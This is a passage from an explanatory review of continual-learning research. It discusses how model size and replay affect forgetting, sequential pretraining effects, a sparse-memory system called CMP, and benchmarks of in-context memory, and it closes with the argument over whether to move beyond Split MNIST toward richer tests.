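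The results on size are less consistent than those on replay. Marek and colleagues found that, among models with equal loss after pretraining, the larger ones forgot less. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) also found that larger models forgot less, while small ones lost up to 80 per cent of the progress they had made in pretraining. Mixing in 1 per cent of the original data reduced the forgetting. But *RL's Razor* (2025) trained models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights on science questions and found the same trade-off between general abilities and accuracy on the new task at every size. The larger models started with better general abilities, but each lost a substantial part of them in reaching high accuracy. That training used no replay. The models may also have had little spare capacity at any size, since developers often train models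 on far more tokens per weight than the 20 in Marek and colleagues' comparison.

*Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2024) argues, as Cho and colleagues do for images, that computing is often a tighter limit than storage, except where privacy rules forbid keeping old data. Marek and colleagues showed that replay also saves computing, because it allows large training steps without the forgetting that such steps otherwise cause.

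One recent result began with small images and then reappeared in language models. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, studied whether early training makes later learning worse, which is a different question from forgetting. They trained fully connected networks of various widths on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST. One group first learned images with random labels and then the real task, and the other group learned the real task from the start. After long training on the real task, they measured

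sensitivity to early data = error of the first group − error of the second group

The difference was large for narrow networks and nearly disappeared for wide ones. The narrow networks learned the real task well when they started with it, so the early training must have caused the damage. They also reused more of the units that had been most active on the random labels.

Harwani and Zheng then trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and a billion weights on code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of training and mostly on English for the second. All ended up worse at English than models trained on English throughout. This fits the result on small images, but these models had also seen only about half as much English. Harwani and Zheng reply that each half was long enough for training largely to level off. They reduced the damage by replacing 30 per cent of the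 updates with English ones throughout training. This resembles replay, but the extra examples come from a later task instead of an earlier one.

A result from language may not carry over to digits either. In *The Art of Not Forgetting*, Atmuri and Bhogarajula (2026) propose CMP, a system that stores sparse codes in a separate memory and updates each part by a local rule, without sending error signals back through all the layers. They trained it on 15 kinds of text in turn, including Wikipedia, Shakespeare, program code and a Hindi corpus. They measured the average rise in bits per byte, the number of bits needed to encode each character-sized unit, where lower is better.

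| Method | Average rise on earlier texts |
|---|---|
| Transformer, plain sequential training | 2.79 bits |
| Transformer, online EWC | 2.25 bits |
| CMP | 0.15 bits |

CMP's advantage on text disappeared on Split MNIST. Atmuri and Bhogarajula fed each image to the system as a sequence of pixels and compared CMP with a dense version that lacked its sparse codes. Backward transfer was −0.0211 for the dense version and −0.0207 for CMP, which is no measurable gain, and they report it as a negative result. The dense version forgot very little, so CMP had almost nothing to improve. The text experiment also used a different comparison, a Transformer, and CMP's advantage there may be overstated because it predicted each text much less accurately than the Transformer did and so had less to forget.

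### Learning without changing the weights

Many current systems learn from experience without further training by keeping a record of earlier work in their context, the text the model reads before answering. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests this with six kinds of work, including programming, forecasting disease outbreaks and playing poker. In one, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with misleading column names. It can learn from early questions how the database stores prices, then answer later ones with fewer searches. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the system learned becomes wrong.

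Asawa and colleagues designed the tasks so that pretraining could not supply the answers, which deals with the overlap problem directly. They also ran each system a second time with no memory between questions. The score is

gain = (average with memory − average without memory) ÷ (highest possible average − average without memory)

If a system averages 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15 ÷ 0.60 = 25 per cent. The score without memory is the baseline, just as an untrained network provides the baseline for forward transfer. Using it removes the advantage of a model that was better to begin with.

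| System | Model | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Full record in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% |
| Claude Code (a programming agent) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% |
| Mem0 (automatic memory search) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% |
| Full record in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% |
| Notes written by the model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% |
| ACE (a playbook of lessons) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% |

Keeping the full record worked best and cost about half as much to run as ACE. Simple baselines did well on the small image tests too. But the uncertainty is several points for most systems, and Mem0 did as well as the full record with the same model, so the table doesn't show that dedicated memory is useless. The models are also several months old, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Asawa and colleagues tested no method that changes the weights.

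The weights stay fixed in this test, so the failures differ from those of a network trained on digits. Systems kept early conclusions that later feedback contradicted, or relied too much on the most recent questions. Asawa and colleagues separate these two failures by measuring both the gain on the first question after a change in the task, when the system can use only old knowledge, and the gain on the questions that follow. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with the full record, showed almost no gain on those first questions.

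Later benchmarks give similar results. *AhaBench* (2026) tests models on new mysteries with and without experience of earlier ones. Qwen 3.6 Plus benefited most clearly, gaining 12.57 points, but every model scored far lower than it did when given hints. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) surveys other tests, which use news in the order it appeared or the sequence of problems reported for one software project.

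### Whether to leave small datasets behind

Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification*, argue that the problem goes beyond image size. They grant that splitting a dataset by class gives simple, transparent, reproducible tests. But researchers compare many methods only on such tests, and some methods depend on assumptions that hold nowhere else. They give four examples.

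One network reads facial expressions by judging which of 12 muscle groups are active. Several can be active at once, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible combinations, and 32 groups would give 4.3 billion. A replay method such as iCaRL stores an equal number of typical images for each class, but this task has no sensible list of classes.

In the second, a robot arm must keep its hand on the surface of an imaginary sphere for safety. EWC keeps the weights close to their old values, on the assumption that this keeps the outputs acceptable. But a small change in the weights can still move the hand off the surface, where it may hit something. Accuracy on digits does not reveal this error, because a slight change in the output usually leaves the label the same.

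The third is a robot that pushes a box whose contents shift. The right place to push depends on the centre of mass, which varies continuously, so there are no separate tasks to label or boundaries at which to compute importance. Where the old data was sparse, the network should also be free to revise its behaviour. Some changes on old cases are then improvements, and a penalty that treats all change as forgetting would prevent them.

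Mitchell and colleagues reasoned through these examples but did not run the experiments. The examples show that applying the standard methods directly would go wrong, but a modified version might not. Marek and colleagues' later results with language models give some support to Mitchell and colleagues' case for methods that can generate data. Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues made a related argument in 2023 in *Continual Learning*, a review of the field's applications. They found that most papers at the main conferences limited how much old data a method could store. They also described problems where other limits often matter more, such as correcting facts in a trained model, learning on a personal device and making retraining cheaper.

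Farquhar and Gal put fixing the experiments first. Their criticisms of Split and Permuted MNIST apply equally to tests on CIFAR-100, because using a separate head for each task hides the same weakness whatever the images show. They also list harder conditions that need no new images: unclear boundaries between tasks, tasks that change continuously or share classes, much longer sequences, and limits on time and memory. Most of these can be created by changing the order in which the digits are presented. They consider specialised datasets useful within a subfield but too narrow to represent continual learning as a whole.

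The evidence partly supports each side. Tests with a shared head revealed EWC's weakness on digits, and the same weakness appeared on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, so a small test with a corrected design predicted a result on larger ones. The old design would have hidden the weakness even with harder images. But no version of Split MNIST could have shown that stored photographs may take more memory than the network, or how much a pretrained model has already learned about the test. Split MNIST also cannot represent tasks like Mitchell and colleagues' robot arm, which needs outputs other than labels.

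The results on CLEAR are the hardest to attribute to one cause, because the benchmark changed several things at once. GDumb's fall to last place and EWC's near-parity with replay could come from the larger images, the gradual change or the fixed labels. Farquhar and Gal's view implies that the pattern of change matters most, in which case slowly rotating digits with fixed labels should give the same ranking. Loke and colleagues tested EWC on digits that turned 10 degrees per task, and their results are consistent with this, but they did not test replay or GDumb. Running all the methods on CLEAR with its photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels would separate the effect of image size from the effect of change over time.
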